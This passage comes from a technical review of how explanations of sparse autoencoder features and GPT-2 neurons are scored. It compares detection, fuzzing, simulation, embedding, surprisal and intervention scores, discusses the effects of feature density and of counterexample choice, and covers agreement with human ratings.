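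Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, reflect a signal in the language model. Researchers had worried that these features were by-products of SAE training. The study mainly used 16,000-feature dictionaries for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues removed the directions used by one dictionary's dense features from the language model's activations, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features still appeared.

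Some of these features are easy to describe but hard to test on passages. In early layers, many respond to what the paper calls meaningful words: nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Whether a token is one of these predicts whether the feature is active with an AUC of about 0.8. But nearly every 32-token passage contains a noun or a verb, so a scorer given this explanation would accept almost every passage in a detection test, and the explanation would score close to 0.5. Other dense features track how far a token is from the start of the text, which a scorer can't tell from a 32-token passage taken from the middle.

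Dense features near the end of the model are more closely tied to its output. In layer 25, a fifth of them raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One of these is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. "Promotes words beginning with R" is a good explanation of this feature, but a scorer using it to predict activations would have to work out where such a word is likely to come next. About 40% of the layer's dense features are aligned with directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of them affect how confident the prediction is.

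Some features in the middle layers are active over long runs of tokens and seem to follow the text's current topic. Sun and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain one of these features from five passages at a time. Passages from the same document produced specific explanations, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, while passages from different documents produced vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

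That could simply mean that five passages from one document make any explanation too narrow. Sun and colleagues therefore also steered the model by pushing the feature's value up while the model wrote, and asked a judge which of two opposed features the result resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge couldn't decide in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same document, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. This supports the idea that the feature's meaning is consistent within a document but not across documents. If so, no single phrase will predict its activations across a corpus, and a standard pipeline will produce the vague kind of explanation because it collects passages from all over the corpus.

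Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for each end of a single scale, so an explanation of one feature describes only half of what the model represents. Sun and colleagues could account for fewer than half of all dense features and did not compute detection or fuzzing scores for any. Their taxonomy does suggest several reasons why a dense feature might score badly, and having no meaning is only one of them.

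### Scores measured against frequency

There are surprisingly few direct measurements of how explanation scores vary with density. An early and indirect one is in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, who correlated simulation scores with the shape of each feature's distribution of activations. The correlation was -0.09 with the mean, 0.20 with skew and 0.15 with kurtosis, according to their table, though their text gives 0.19 and 0.24 for the last two. Skew and kurtosis are both high when a few values lie far above the rest. For a feature that is only ever 0 or 1, skew is

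$$\frac{1-2d}{\sqrt{d(1-d)}},$$

or 2.7 at a density of 10% and 32 at 0.1%. A positive correlation with skew therefore hints that rarer features score better. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores, and real activations can be skewed for reasons other than rarity.

The set-up also favoured rare features. Each score came from five of a feature's strongest 64-token passages and five random ones. The random passages had to contain some variation in activation, so the feature was active somewhere in every test passage. Scores on random passages alone were much lower, but Cunningham and colleagues expected that test to be biased against sparse features.

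In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this more directly by plotting scores against feature frequency for 131,000-feature dictionaries trained on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their scorer estimated how strongly the most active token in each passage would activate the feature, and the score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual activations. Scores tended to fall as frequency rose, regardless of how many features the dictionary allowed to be active at once. However, some dictionaries trained to avoid very frequent features still had fairly frequent ones that scored well.

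Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, report a similar pattern in a very different model, which predicts protein structures. Its equivalent of a token is a residue, a single amino acid in the protein's chain. They used intruder detection, which doesn't require an explanation of the feature. A judge sees four passages that activate the feature and one intruder, and has to identify the intruder. They mention that almost no feature in a high-frequency band was clearly interpretable, but give no figures. In a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, 17 of 141 features (12%) passed.

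"Low-frequency" is also relative in this study. Of the dictionary's 2,048 features, 256 are non-zero at every residue. That is an average density of 12.5%, which is already dense by the standard of Sun and colleagues. The study therefore provides little evidence about features at the densities common in language models.

The downward trend that Smith and colleagues found seems real, but it has at least two possible causes. Frequent features may be harder to describe, as the work on dense features suggests. Rare features also get easier tests, since random text seldom comes close to activating them. Comparing scores across frequencies with equally difficult counterexamples would help separate these effects, but none of these studies did that.

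### Features dropped before scoring

Many rare features never get a score. In the large Gemma dictionaries of Paulo and colleagues, 30% of features were active no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% in a 16,000-feature dictionary for the same model. Two hundred activations in 10 million tokens is a density of 0.002%, which barely provides the 140 activating passages that their procedure needs.

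Whether a feature counts as rare depends on the text used to measure it. With a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data, the share of features with fewer than 200 activations fell from 30% to 15%, and the share that never activated fell from 15% to 1%. On the original corpus, using passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256 reduced the never-active share to 5%. At least some of the features that a filter removes are therefore rare only in the sample the researcher used.

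Filters of this kind are common. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any feature that varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 passages. Jedryszek and Crook kept only features that activated in at least ten proteins and had a density of at most 85%. *ScopeSAE* (2026) draws 100 features from those that pass an activation threshold and a minimum number of contexts, and averages their scores. It calls the features in this pool "interpretable features", although they have passed only these two filters at that stage.

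The average score after filtering describes only the surviving features. Suppose that the survivors average 0.75 on detection in both of the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues compared, and that a filter had dropped every feature below 200 activations. If the dropped features would have scored at chance, the averages over all features are 0.675 for the large dictionary and 0.725 for the small one, so the dictionaries differ even though their filtered scores are equal. The filtered average could also be too low, because a feature that responds to one rare phrase may be very easy to explain, given enough examples of it.

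Smith and colleagues raise a related problem with the average itself. A dictionary could devote most of its features to specific pairs of words and leave a few incomprehensible, constantly active ones to do the rest of the work, and it would still have an excellent average. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency,

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i},$$

where $s_i$ is a feature's score and $f_i$ its frequency. Take 990 features that score 0.9 with a frequency of 0.05%, and ten that score 0.2 with a frequency of 30%. The plain average is 0.89 and the weighted one is 0.30.

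The weighted figure is closer to what someone would find by picking a token and looking up the features active on it. But it is almost entirely determined by ten features, the dense ones, for which the tests are least suitable. It seems best to report both averages, as Smith and colleagues did, along with the number of features that got no score.

Training a dictionary to have fewer dense features may not solve the problem either. Smith and colleagues added a penalty on frequent features, which largely eliminated them, but they warn that the penalty may just have split each one into several rarer features that are no easier to understand.

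### Why random counterexamples are too easy

Counterexamples are plentiful for rare features but, as the algebra showed, random ones hardly penalise an explanation that is too broad. If a feature fires on the word "key" only in discussions of music, few random counterexamples will contain "key", so the explanation "the word 'key'" will score nearly the same as "the word 'key' in discussions of music".

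The protein features give a rare measurement of how much the choice of counterexamples matters, because the most obvious incomplete explanation of each, the name of an amino acid, is easy to apply perfectly. Jedryszek and Crook computed the simulation score of a rule that predicts 1 wherever a feature's main amino acid occurs and 0 everywhere else. Ten of their 17 interpretable features respond to the amino acid only in particular surroundings, such as places where the protein binds zinc. On random stretches of protein, the rule's median score for these ten was 0.08, so it is a poor explanation. On a mix of five top and five random stretches, its median was 0.47, compared with an average of 0.15 for GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. The rule scored higher on the mixed sample because that sample contained too few places where the amino acid occurred and the feature was inactive.

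In 150 intruder trials, the counterexample happened to share the genuine passages' obvious property, their most common highlighted amino acid. The judge was right in 15% of these trials, compared with 35% in other trials with the same features and 20% expected from guessing. The judge had therefore been relying on the amino acid and could not use the context. The prompt probably made this worse by telling the judge to start with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid.

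### Finding harder counterexamples

Counterexamples are easy to make from the activating passages themselves, as EleutherAI did in its 2024 version of fuzzing by marking the wrong tokens. This method particularly suits dense features because it needs no inactive passages. But the scorer rejected almost none of the wrongly marked passages. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. If so, the score measures the scorer's limits more than the explanation's.

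Another approach is to have a language model write passages that fit the explanation and check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this with ten passages for each of 300 explanations, and a significant fraction of the explanations produced no activating passages. Such failures suggest that the explanation left out some necessary context, though the model may also have written poor passages. Success is weaker evidence, because a model given only "stop" as the explanation of the "don't stop" feature mentioned earlier might happen to write "don't stop" every time.

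A third source of counterexamples, used by EleutherAI, is passages that activate features with decoder directions near the target's. Such features are often active together, so a passage chosen for one may also activate the target, in which case it isn't a counterexample. EleutherAI had not dealt with this thoroughly and put the results in an appendix. In the protein study, intruder passages activated the target feature in 5.8% of trials, mostly for the densest features, and in 22 of 24 trials for one of them. Excluding these trials hardly changed overall accuracy, but it left that one feature with only two trials, on which it reached the pass mark.

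Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search by text instead. They choose inactive sentences similar to the activating ones, which for the invented feature might be sentences about pianos or lost keys. With these counterexamples, they found that existing methods tend to produce explanations that are too broad. Writing explanations in a structured format with separate components and refining them step by step through a branching search both improved quality. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply the idea to features that supposedly represent reasoning. To test whether a feature responds to reasoning or only to words that tend to accompany it, they look for counterexamples with a language model's guidance and insert particular tokens into text.

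Harder counterexamples make the test more informative, but the raw score needs care. Let $h$ be the share of all passages that are near misses, $F_h$ the rate at which the scorer wrongly accepts them, and $F_e$ the rate for other inactive passages. The earlier formula for precision then becomes

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + hF_h + (1-p-h)F_e}.$$

Suppose the musical sense of "key" occurs in 0.1% of passages and other senses in another 0.1%. The explanation "the word 'key'" then has $R=F_h=1$ and $F_e=0$, like the broad explanation in the earlier worked example. Its precision is 0.5, but its balanced accuracy against random passages is nearly perfect. Against near misses alone, its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as that of an explanation with no information, although it correctly rules out 99.8% of all text. Testing near misses and random passages separately and combining the results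 with the formula gives the right answer, provided $h$ can be estimated. Estimating $h$ is simple for a word but much harder for a theme, and measuring a very small $F_e$ still takes many random passages.

### Explanations that fit many features

An explanation can predict a feature's activations well and still fail to distinguish it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among about seven equally likely features.

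These numbers probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary, because the features were not a random sample and many of the Gemma ones concern the same few grammatical ideas. The 101 "plural nouns" features are also spread over 18 layers and two models, and it isn't surprising that a model represents plurality in many layers. But some collisions occur within a single layer and component, one of which has ten features labelled "she". The experts' notes also include details missing from the short labels, such as that some "plural nouns" features are active mainly in algebra or scientific writing. McCann expects machine-written explanations to collide more often, but has not measured this.

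McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect this. For a feature $f$, it takes the $k$ features whose active texts overlap most with those of $f$, measured as the number of texts that activate both divided by the number that activate either. For each neighbour $g$, the test samples $m$ pairs of texts, one that activates $f$ but not $g$ and one that activates $g$ but not $f$. A judge reads the explanation of $f$ and estimates the probability that each text activates $f$. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates $f$ gets the higher probability. Choosing texts that activate exactly one of the two features also avoids the co-occurrence problem that EleutherAI ran into.

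If $f$ responds to musical keys and $g$ to car keys, the explanation "the word 'key'" should score about 0.5 and "the word 'key' in discussions of music" close to 1. McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, so the judge reads 64 texts per feature, fewer than the 200 in the detection test of Paulo and colleagues.

Under this definition, the comparison is undefined when every text that activates $f$ also activates $g$, as when $g$ responds to every "key" and $f$ only to musical ones. Explanations are most likely to be too broad in such cases. A revised definition could use texts that activate only $g$ as counterexamples and compare them with any text that activates $f$.

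McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. It seems too crude to be useful, since the penalty disappears if the generator writes "nouns in the plural" instead, and it applies equally to features that really do the same thing in different layers. McCann has not yet computed the discrimination score for any explanations, so we don't know how often explanations with high detection scores would fail it.

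## The same explanations scored in several ways

Comparing papers reveals little about how the scores differ, because the features, passages and scorers usually differ too. Paulo and colleagues avoided most of this problem by computing five scores for the same 800 explanations. The features came from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features for each layer. They tested each explanation on the mix of passages described earlier, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. They used Llama 3.1 70B for simulation, fuzzing and detection scoring, the base version of that model for surprisal scoring, and a much smaller model for embedding scoring.

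The table gives the rank correlation between each pair of scores. The correlation is 1 if two scores rank the explanations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Ordinary Pearson correlations differ from these by at most 0.02.

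If the scores are roughly normally distributed, fuzzing and simulation would rank two randomly chosen explanations in the same order about 78% of the time. Detection and simulation would do so about 65% of the time, and surprisal and simulation about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

### Marked tokens and whole passages

The scores can be ordered as simulation, fuzzing, detection, embedding and surprisal. Each correlates at 0.71 to 0.79 with the next, and the correlations fall steadily as the scores get further apart. The order matches how much each test depends on individual tokens. The scorer has to find the active tokens in simulation, sees them marked in fuzzing, and can ignore them in detection. Embedding scoring represents the whole passage as one list of numbers, in which a single active token may count for little. Surprisal scoring adds up the probabilities of all the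 tokens, so the active ones make up a small part of the result. Surprisal's correlations suggest that it mostly reflects general context, although Paulo and colleagues expected it to reflect specific tokens as well.

Fuzzing is related to both of its neighbours, but for different reasons. Like simulation, it involves judging particular tokens, but the scorer can often reject the wrong marks by topic, as in detection. The correlation between detection and simulation among explanations with equal fuzzing scores is approximately

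$$\frac{0.44 - 0.73\times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.73^2)(1-0.75^2)}} \approx -0.24 .$$

The correlation is slightly negative. This makes sense if an explanation can reach a given fuzzing score either by naming the right tokens or by describing the right context, because an explanation that relies more on one will tend to rely less on the other.

The choice of passages may widen the gap between simulation and detection. Paulo and colleagues list both activating and non-activating passages for this comparison, but they describe simulation as traditionally using only activating ones. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which used their pipeline on Pythia, Llama and Gemma models, ran simulation that way. When simulation includes no non-activating passages, an explanation that fits far too much text is penalized on detection but not on simulation.

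All of these correlations compare explanations of different features, and some features are easier to explain than others. Any reasonable explanation of a feature that is active on one distinctive word will score well on most tests, which raises the correlations. Chen found a possible sign of this in 50 GPT-2 features, using a simulation rule that ignored the explanation and always predicted activity at the centre of the passage. The rule's scores had rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.50 with fuzzing scores from two Gemini models. Chen notes that the scorers may have used the same cue, or that sharply active features may be easier on both tests. Either way, the scores could agree less often about rival explanations of a single feature than the table suggests.

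### Four explanations on which the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues discuss four explanations that did well on one score and badly on another:

| Feature | Explanation, in brief | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, no. 2 | Linking verbs | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 |
| Layer 8, no. 281 | Web addresses with query parameters | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 |
| Layer 24, no. 8 | Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation, 0.73 | Embedding, 0.43 |
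| Layer 16, no. 10 | Words for connection or movement | Embedding, 0.74 | Simulation, 0.04 |

One feature's explanation is "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and it adds that their tone is often formal or descriptive. The feature is active on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". When these words were marked, the scorer accepted them as linking verbs. Without the marks, it rejected both passages and accepted others where the feature was inactive, including one that ended "is better in the long run". Most English passages contain a linking verb, and the remark about tone didn't help the scorer choose among them.

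Paulo and colleagues conclude that the explanation is specific about the tokens but too vague about the context. It would help a reader understand why a word is highlighted, but not predict where the feature will be active. The verb follows "this" in both genuine examples, so a better explanation might have mentioned that.

**Web addresses.** This explanation begins "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" and describes them as requesting data or actions from a web page. Fuzzing is easy here because the marked text is either part of a web address or almost certainly not. Simulation is harder because the scorer has to predict which parts of the address are active, which the explanation doesn't specify.

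This alone could produce a simulation score as low as 0.19. Suppose an address takes up 20 of the 32 tokens in each passage, and the feature is equally active on two of them. A scorer that marks the whole address has $TP=2$, $FP=18$, $FN=0$ and $TN=12$ in each passage, so

$$r=\frac{2\times 12}{\sqrt{20\times 2\times 30\times 12}}=0.20 .$$

The explanation therefore probably identifies the right part of the text but doesn't fully describe what the feature responds to there. The fuzzing score doesn't confirm the detail about query parameters either, because random passages would rarely contain an address without query parameters.

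The explanation for a feature that is active on the word "plus" begins "Prevalence of logical operators and conjunctions in text", then mentions addition, contrast and supplementary details. The scorer correctly predicted that only "plus" would be active in "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs". It also got "Plus my potato bread I made on the ANZAC Day" right. The embedding score is low because sentences about building costs and potato bread don't resemble a description of logical operators.

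The low embedding score reveals little about this explanation, but the high simulation score may be too high. "And" is also a conjunction, and it appears in the sentence about costs, where the scorer correctly predicted no activation. The scorer seems to have applied a narrower meaning than the explanation gives, perhaps because of the reference to addition. "The word 'plus'" would be a more useful explanation for a human reader.

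**Connection and movement.** The last explanation lists several kinds of word, such as verbs and prepositions, that join clauses or "indicate direction, movement, or progression", typically within a series of events. In one passage, the scorer missed the real activation in "to close down" but predicted activity on "waited" and "to" in a later sentence, "Everybody waited for Mr. Smith to speak". The embedding model did well because most activating passages mention movement.

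The low score deserves more weight here. The explanation describes a theme that these passages share, but a simulation score of 0.04 is close to what a random explanation would get. The explanation's wording also covers a large share of the words in any English sentence, so it barely helps a reader find the active ones.

Paulo and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the differences and don't say how common each kind is.

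### Better scorers and different aims

A low score can mean that the explanation is poor or that the scorer used it badly. To see how much the scorer mattered, Paulo and colleagues repeated simulation for 100 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Llama 3.1 70B. When Llama was the simulation scorer, the correlations were lower on these 100 features than on the full 800.

| Rank correlation of simulation with | Llama simulates | Claude simulates |
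|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Every correlation rose by 0.06 to 0.08, so some of the original disagreement probably came from Llama's mistakes. However, the gap between fuzzing and detection barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.37.

Simulation scores also rise more with a stronger scorer than fuzzing and detection scores do. For the same explanations, the median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 with the 70B model and 0.33 with Claude. With the same three scorers, median fuzzing scores were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.76, and median detection scores were 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72, so neither rose between the 70B model and Claude. Chen found a larger difference in simulation scores on 49 GPT-2 features. With identical passages and explanations, they averaged 0.19 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.33 with Jev, a commercial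 model that chooses among set answers instead of writing text. A simulation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

Could all the disagreement be scorer error, so that a perfect scorer would make the scores agree? The correlations among the 800 explanations suggest not. Suppose that all the scores measured a single quality, each with its own independent errors. Each correlation would then be the product of two numbers, one for how accurately each score measures that quality. With $S$, $F$, $D$ and $E$ for simulation, fuzzing, detection and embedding, it follows that

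$$r_{SF}\, r_{DE} = r_{SD}\, r_{FE} .$$

The left side is $0.75\times 0.71=0.53$, and the right side is $0.44\times 0.41=0.18$. A more accurate simulation scorer would multiply both sides by the same factor, so it couldn't make them equal. Errors common to two tests could break the equality, and simulation, fuzzing and detection did share a scorer. But detection agrees better with embedding scoring, which used a different model, than with simulation. The two sides most likely differ because the tests measure different things.

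The scorer's instructions may also hide differences between explanations. Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt includes a worked example about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The example answer counts a passage that mentions only a tackle and a guard as a match, but not one about a defensive end. This could lead the scorer to ignore the specific part of an explanation, which is often what makes it better than a vaguer one.

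Some disagreement is noise from the choice of passages. Van der Ben and colleagues report a case in which five samples of passages produced nearly identical explanations of a feature for algebra. The detection score was 0.65 every time, while the simulation score ranged from -0.18 to 0.73.

### Results on other models

In earlier work on GPT-2, EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. But for explanations written from randomly sampled activating passages, it found no correlation between detection and fuzzing, compared with 0.73 in its later Gemma study.

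The later change in where fuzzing places its wrong marks may account for part of this. In the GPT-2 version, the scorer couldn't reject a wrongly marked passage by topic, because the topic was right. Once the wrong marks moved to inactive passages, the scorer could use the same information as in detection, so the two scores would agree more. The language model, the dictionary and the explanations also changed, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the new marking explains. If it explains a lot, the 0.73 partly reflects easier counterexamples.

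*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It covers 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Fuzzing and detection scores correlated at 0.71, close to the Gemma figure, even though this study used F1 instead of accuracy. It didn't include simulation, so the evidence that simulation and detection often disagree still comes mainly from Gemma.

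### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 of the explanations against a total of 700 passages, with at least five passages per explanation. The raters had four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The rank correlations between the average ratings and the automated scores were:

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
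|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

The gap between the top three and the bottom two is large. Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.79 with 81 explanations.

The rating task may also have favoured fuzzing. The top grade depends on which tokens were active, so the raters presumably saw those tokens marked. Judging whether an explanation fits marked tokens is very close to what the scorer does in fuzzing. The raters didn't have to find the active tokens themselves, which simulation requires, or sort unmarked passages, which detection requires. With only four options, they also had no obvious way to penalise an explanation for fitting passages where the feature is inactive.

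The SmolLM2 study helps test this suspicion. Paulo and Belrose had both people and language models do intruder detection, a task the protein study also used. The judge sees no explanation, but each passage has highlighted tokens, which are the active ones in the genuine passages and random ones in the intruder. The table shows how accuracy on this task correlated with the two scores.

| Judge in the intruder task | Correlation with fuzzing | Correlation with detection |
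|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Language model | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Fuzzing again agrees better with the human results, but it also agrees better with those of a language model doing the same task. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from the highlighted tokens, not from anything particular to human judgement.

Scores also appear to depend more on the task than on who does it. Claude's and the human judges' scores correlated at 0.84 on intruder detection, higher than the 0.71 between fuzzing and detection when language models did both. However, the human judges were the paper's authors, and they saw only 10 to 20 prompts for most features. Paulo and Belrose point out that people and models did not do exactly the same task in the Gemma study.

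The human ratings are good evidence that fuzzing scores reflect how well readers think an explanation fits marked tokens, but weaker evidence that fuzzing is the best score overall. If the raters had instead predicted which unmarked passages would activate the feature, detection might well have done better than fuzzing.

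## Steering and ablation experiments: do explanations predict a feature's effects?

The five scores in the Gemma comparison, and the human ratings, all concern when a feature is active. Output-based scores instead test whether an explanation lets a reader predict how the model's output changes when the feature's value changes. An explanation can be good for predicting activations and useless for predicting effects, or the reverse. Suppose the invented feature for musical keys makes the model more likely to write "signature" next. The explanation "the word 'key' in discussions of music" predicts the feature's activations, but a reader would need one like "promotes the word 'signature'" to predict its effect.

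Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B whose effect is easier to describe than its inputs. Raising it makes the model write words to do with reputation, but they found no simple description of the inputs that activate it, and its detection score is only 0.6. The feature activates where a word about reputation is likely to come next, so a scorer would have to predict what Gemma will write next to apply that description. Paulo and colleagues argue that this could become a serious problem with more capable models, because describing a feature's inputs means approximating all the computation that leads up to it, while its effect may stay easy to describe. People who want to steer a model also need to know what its features cause.

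### How intervention scoring works

The intervention score is the average rise in the log probability of the explanation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p_M(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p_M(z\mid g)\big]\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the explanation, $g$ is a continuation the model writes normally, and $i$ is one it writes with the feature altered. The scorer assigns the explanation a probability $p_M$ after reading a continuation. If it gives the explanation "music" a probability of 0.1% after the normal text and 2% after the altered text, that pair contributes $\ln 20$, or 3.0. A score of zero means that altering the feature does not make the explanation more likely.

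For each feature, Paulo and colleagues draw 40 activating passages of 64 tokens from five bands of activation strength, using ten to write the explanation and 30 to score it. They cut each passage off at the first token that activates the feature, so the model starts writing where the feature would naturally be active but has not affected any earlier token. The model then continues each passage twice, for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with a constant added to the feature's value at the last prompt token and every later one.

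The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompt begins with a few worked examples, including a passage about the Great Wall of China with the answer "Asia". The text follows, and then the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The score uses the probability that the model assigns to the explanation as the ending of that sentence.

These explanations are generated differently from the ones scored by fuzzing and detection. The generator, also Llama 3.1 8B, receives each of the ten prompts and the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers altered the feature. It writes a short summary of what the feature promotes, such as "numbers".

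Because a probability cannot exceed 1, $S$ can be at most $-\mathbb{E}[\log p_M(z\mid g)]$. An explanation with a probability of 10% after normal text can gain at most 2.3, while one that starts at 0.01% can gain 9.2. A vague explanation that would suit almost any text therefore has little room to score well. But the starting probability also depends on wording. Longer explanations start lower and can gain more, so a difference between two scores may partly reflect length. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for this.

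Intervention scoring is closer to surprisal scoring than it looks. If the scorer's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p_M(z\mid i)-\log p_M(z)=\log p_M(i\mid z)-\log p_M(i),$$

and the same holds for $g$. Subtracting one from the other removes $p_M(z)$, and $S$ becomes the extra help that the explanation gives in predicting altered text compared with normal text. Surprisal scoring measures the same kind of help for activating and non-activating passages. The main difference is in the texts that the two scores compare.

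### Matching the strength of interventions

A strong enough push makes almost any feature easy to describe, since the model ends up writing the same thing whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength. They define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities $p$ and its probabilities $q$ under the intervention:

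$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the intervention changes nothing, and it grows as the intervention takes probability away from tokens that the model would normally have chosen. Suppose that words about music normally have a total probability of 1%. Raising this to 20%, with all other words shrinking in proportion, gives a divergence of 0.18. Raising it to 90% gives 2.2.

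For each feature, a binary search adjusts the steering strength until the divergence between the steered and original outputs is within 10% of a target. The features then all change the output by about the same amount, and their scores depend on how well a short text describes the change. A feature that promotes one theme should score higher than one that spreads the same amount of change over unrelated words.

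Paulo and colleagues ran two controls. One replaced the SAE with 131,072 random directions, with 50 active at a time. The other kept the real features but shuffled their explanations within each layer. Real features with their own explanations scored higher than either control, and their lead over random directions grew with the strength of the intervention. Random directions had no describable effect even in late layers, where real features scored highest.

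*SAEExplainer* (2026) turns the same idea into a multiple-choice question. A judge reads a description and three sets of text, one produced by amplifying the target feature and two by amplifying random other features, and picks the set that best fits the description. This method also uses KL divergence to set the amplification strength. The score is easier to interpret than a difference of log probabilities because a judge guessing at random would be right one time in three. But two random features will rarely have effects similar to the target's, so a broad description like "music" may score as well as "names of musical keys". Random counterexamples cause the same problem in detection, and using control features with similar effects would make the test harder.

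### Fuzzing and intervention scores for the same features

At layer 32, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. This fits Paulo and colleagues' initial hypothesis that some features score badly on input-based tests because their effects are easier to describe than their inputs. The "reputation" feature is one example.

However, the relation is weak, and other layers show little sign of it. Intervention scores are uniformly low in early layers, which leaves little variation to correlate. The final layer, 41, also shows little correlation, and Paulo and colleagues don't know why.

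The two scores also apply to different explanations. The fuzzing score is for an explanation that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from activating passages, while the intervention score is for one that the 8B model wrote from promoted tokens. The result therefore shows only that features whose inputs are harder to describe have effects that are, on average, slightly easier to describe. It doesn't show whether an explanation with a high fuzzing score predicts a feature's effects badly. To find out, researchers would need to score both explanations of each feature with both methods.

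### GPT-4's best neuron explanations under test

An earlier study by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the explanations themselves, which GPT-4 had written for GPT-2's neurons. It first checked the explanations against activations, using 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Some test sentences contained words that fit the explanation, and others contained tokens that activated the neuron.

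Average recall was 0.50, lower than the precision of 0.64 mentioned earlier, so on average half of the tokens that activated a neuron fell outside its explanation. One neuron was explained as "days of the week", but a sentence containing "Thursday" did not activate it. The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was -0.1. All 300 explanations had high simulation scores, and a narrow range tends to hide a correlation. Still, the differences in simulation score would have been almost useless for choosing among them.

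Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carry the concept that the explanation names. Their method, an interchange intervention, takes a neuron's value from one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another. GPT-2 might complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the value from the first prompt while the model reads the second should change the answer to 2001. In symbols,

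$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow v}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the first prompt, $b$ is the second, $v$ is the value of neuron $a$ on $s$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer from the model's output.

Huang and colleagues applied this to whole groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times or places, which make up 27% of all explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked a layer's neurons by the score of the relevant explanation, swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

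On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except for number neurons, which did somewhat better. A third method ranked neurons by how strongly they activated on words for the concept in the test inputs and how weakly they activated on other words. Neurons chosen this way did far better than both other groups. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking produced 80% of the full effect.

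Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons causally carry the stated concepts, but this doesn't show that the explanations are false. Swapping a single neuron never changed the answer on any task they tried, so GPT-2 seems to spread these concepts over hundreds of neurons. If it does, even an accurate explanation of one neuron would have no visible effect to predict.

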